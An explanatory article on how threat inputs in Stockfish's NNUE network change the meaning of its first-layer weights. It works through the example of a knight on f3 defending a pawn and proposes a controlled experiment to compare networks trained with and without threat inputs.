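Whole releases have gained much more Elo than new features have. Version 18, the first with threat inputs, was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17, and version 19 was up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. But Stockfish also lists improvements to the search, speed and training in version 18. Version 19 dropped the small network and introduced a training method that accounts for the rounding of weights in the finished file. Training can improve the evaluation without any new features. In August 2026, a network trained with a different optimiser was slightly slower than its predecessor but evaluated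 positions better, which outweighed the loss of speed in very long games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

### The knight on f3 after threat inputs

Suppose White has a king on g1, a knight on f3 and a pawn on e5. Before November 2025, the network had to work out from the two pieces' own features that the knight defends the pawn. In the current design, this relation has its own features:

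| | White's perspective | Black's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | my knight f3 | their knight f6 |
| Pawn | my pawn e5 | their pawn e4 |
| Relation | my knight f3 defends my pawn e5 | their knight f6 defends their pawn e4 |

The first two rows leave out the king's square, which is still part of every piece-square feature. The relation depends on the king only through the mirroring of the board. In White's list, its weights are the same whether the king is on g1, h1 or e1, so a reader has one number per hidden unit instead of one for each king bucket.

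A chess player would call this relation "the knight defends the pawn", so some first-layer weights now correspond directly to things players talk about. But like a piece-square weight, such a weight has no fixed effect on the score, so it isn't the value of defending the pawn.

The old unit, with a bias of −0.3 and two weights of 0.3, can be replaced by one with a bias of 0 and a single weight of 0.3 for the relation. The new unit gives the same outputs, and its weights for the knight and the pawn can both be 0. It can also have a weight of 0.3 for a knight on c3 defending a pawn on d5 without mixing up the two cases. The old unit's knight board had a high value on f3. That value could be gone from the new unit's board, although the network still detects the same relation.

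More gradual changes are also possible. Suppose a knight on f3 should add 0.1 to some unit's total, plus 0.2 if it defends a pawn on d4, which it does in half of the training positions. With only one weight for the knight, a network might settle on the average:

0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2.

With a separate input for the defence, the knight's weight could fall to 0.1, even though a knight on f3 is as valuable as before. Central knights will often switch on more threat inputs than knights on the rim. Part of the preference for the centre could therefore move from the piece-square weights to the threat weights, and a picture of the piece-square weights might look flatter. Some of the preference would probably remain, because an attack on an empty square doesn't switch on a threat input.

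A change in June 2026 merged the engine's two accumulators, so the engine no longer stores separate sums for piece-square features and threats. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026), the change made the engine about 2.5% faster on the programmer's computer without altering any scores. Finding how much of a unit's total comes from piece-square features now requires adding up their weights separately.

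Findings about older networks may therefore not apply to current ones. These findings include the pictures of hidden units, all drawn from networks without threat inputs, and the 2023 probes for threats and king safety. None of the commit messages and announcements described here compares the piece-square weights before and after the change. Comparing Stockfish's networks from October and December 2025 would not isolate the effect of threat inputs if the number of hidden units or the training also differed. A better experiment would train several pairs of networks of the same size on the same data, one with threat inputs and one without. The piece-square output would be the easiest part to compare because its numbers, unlike the hidden units, have the same order in every network.
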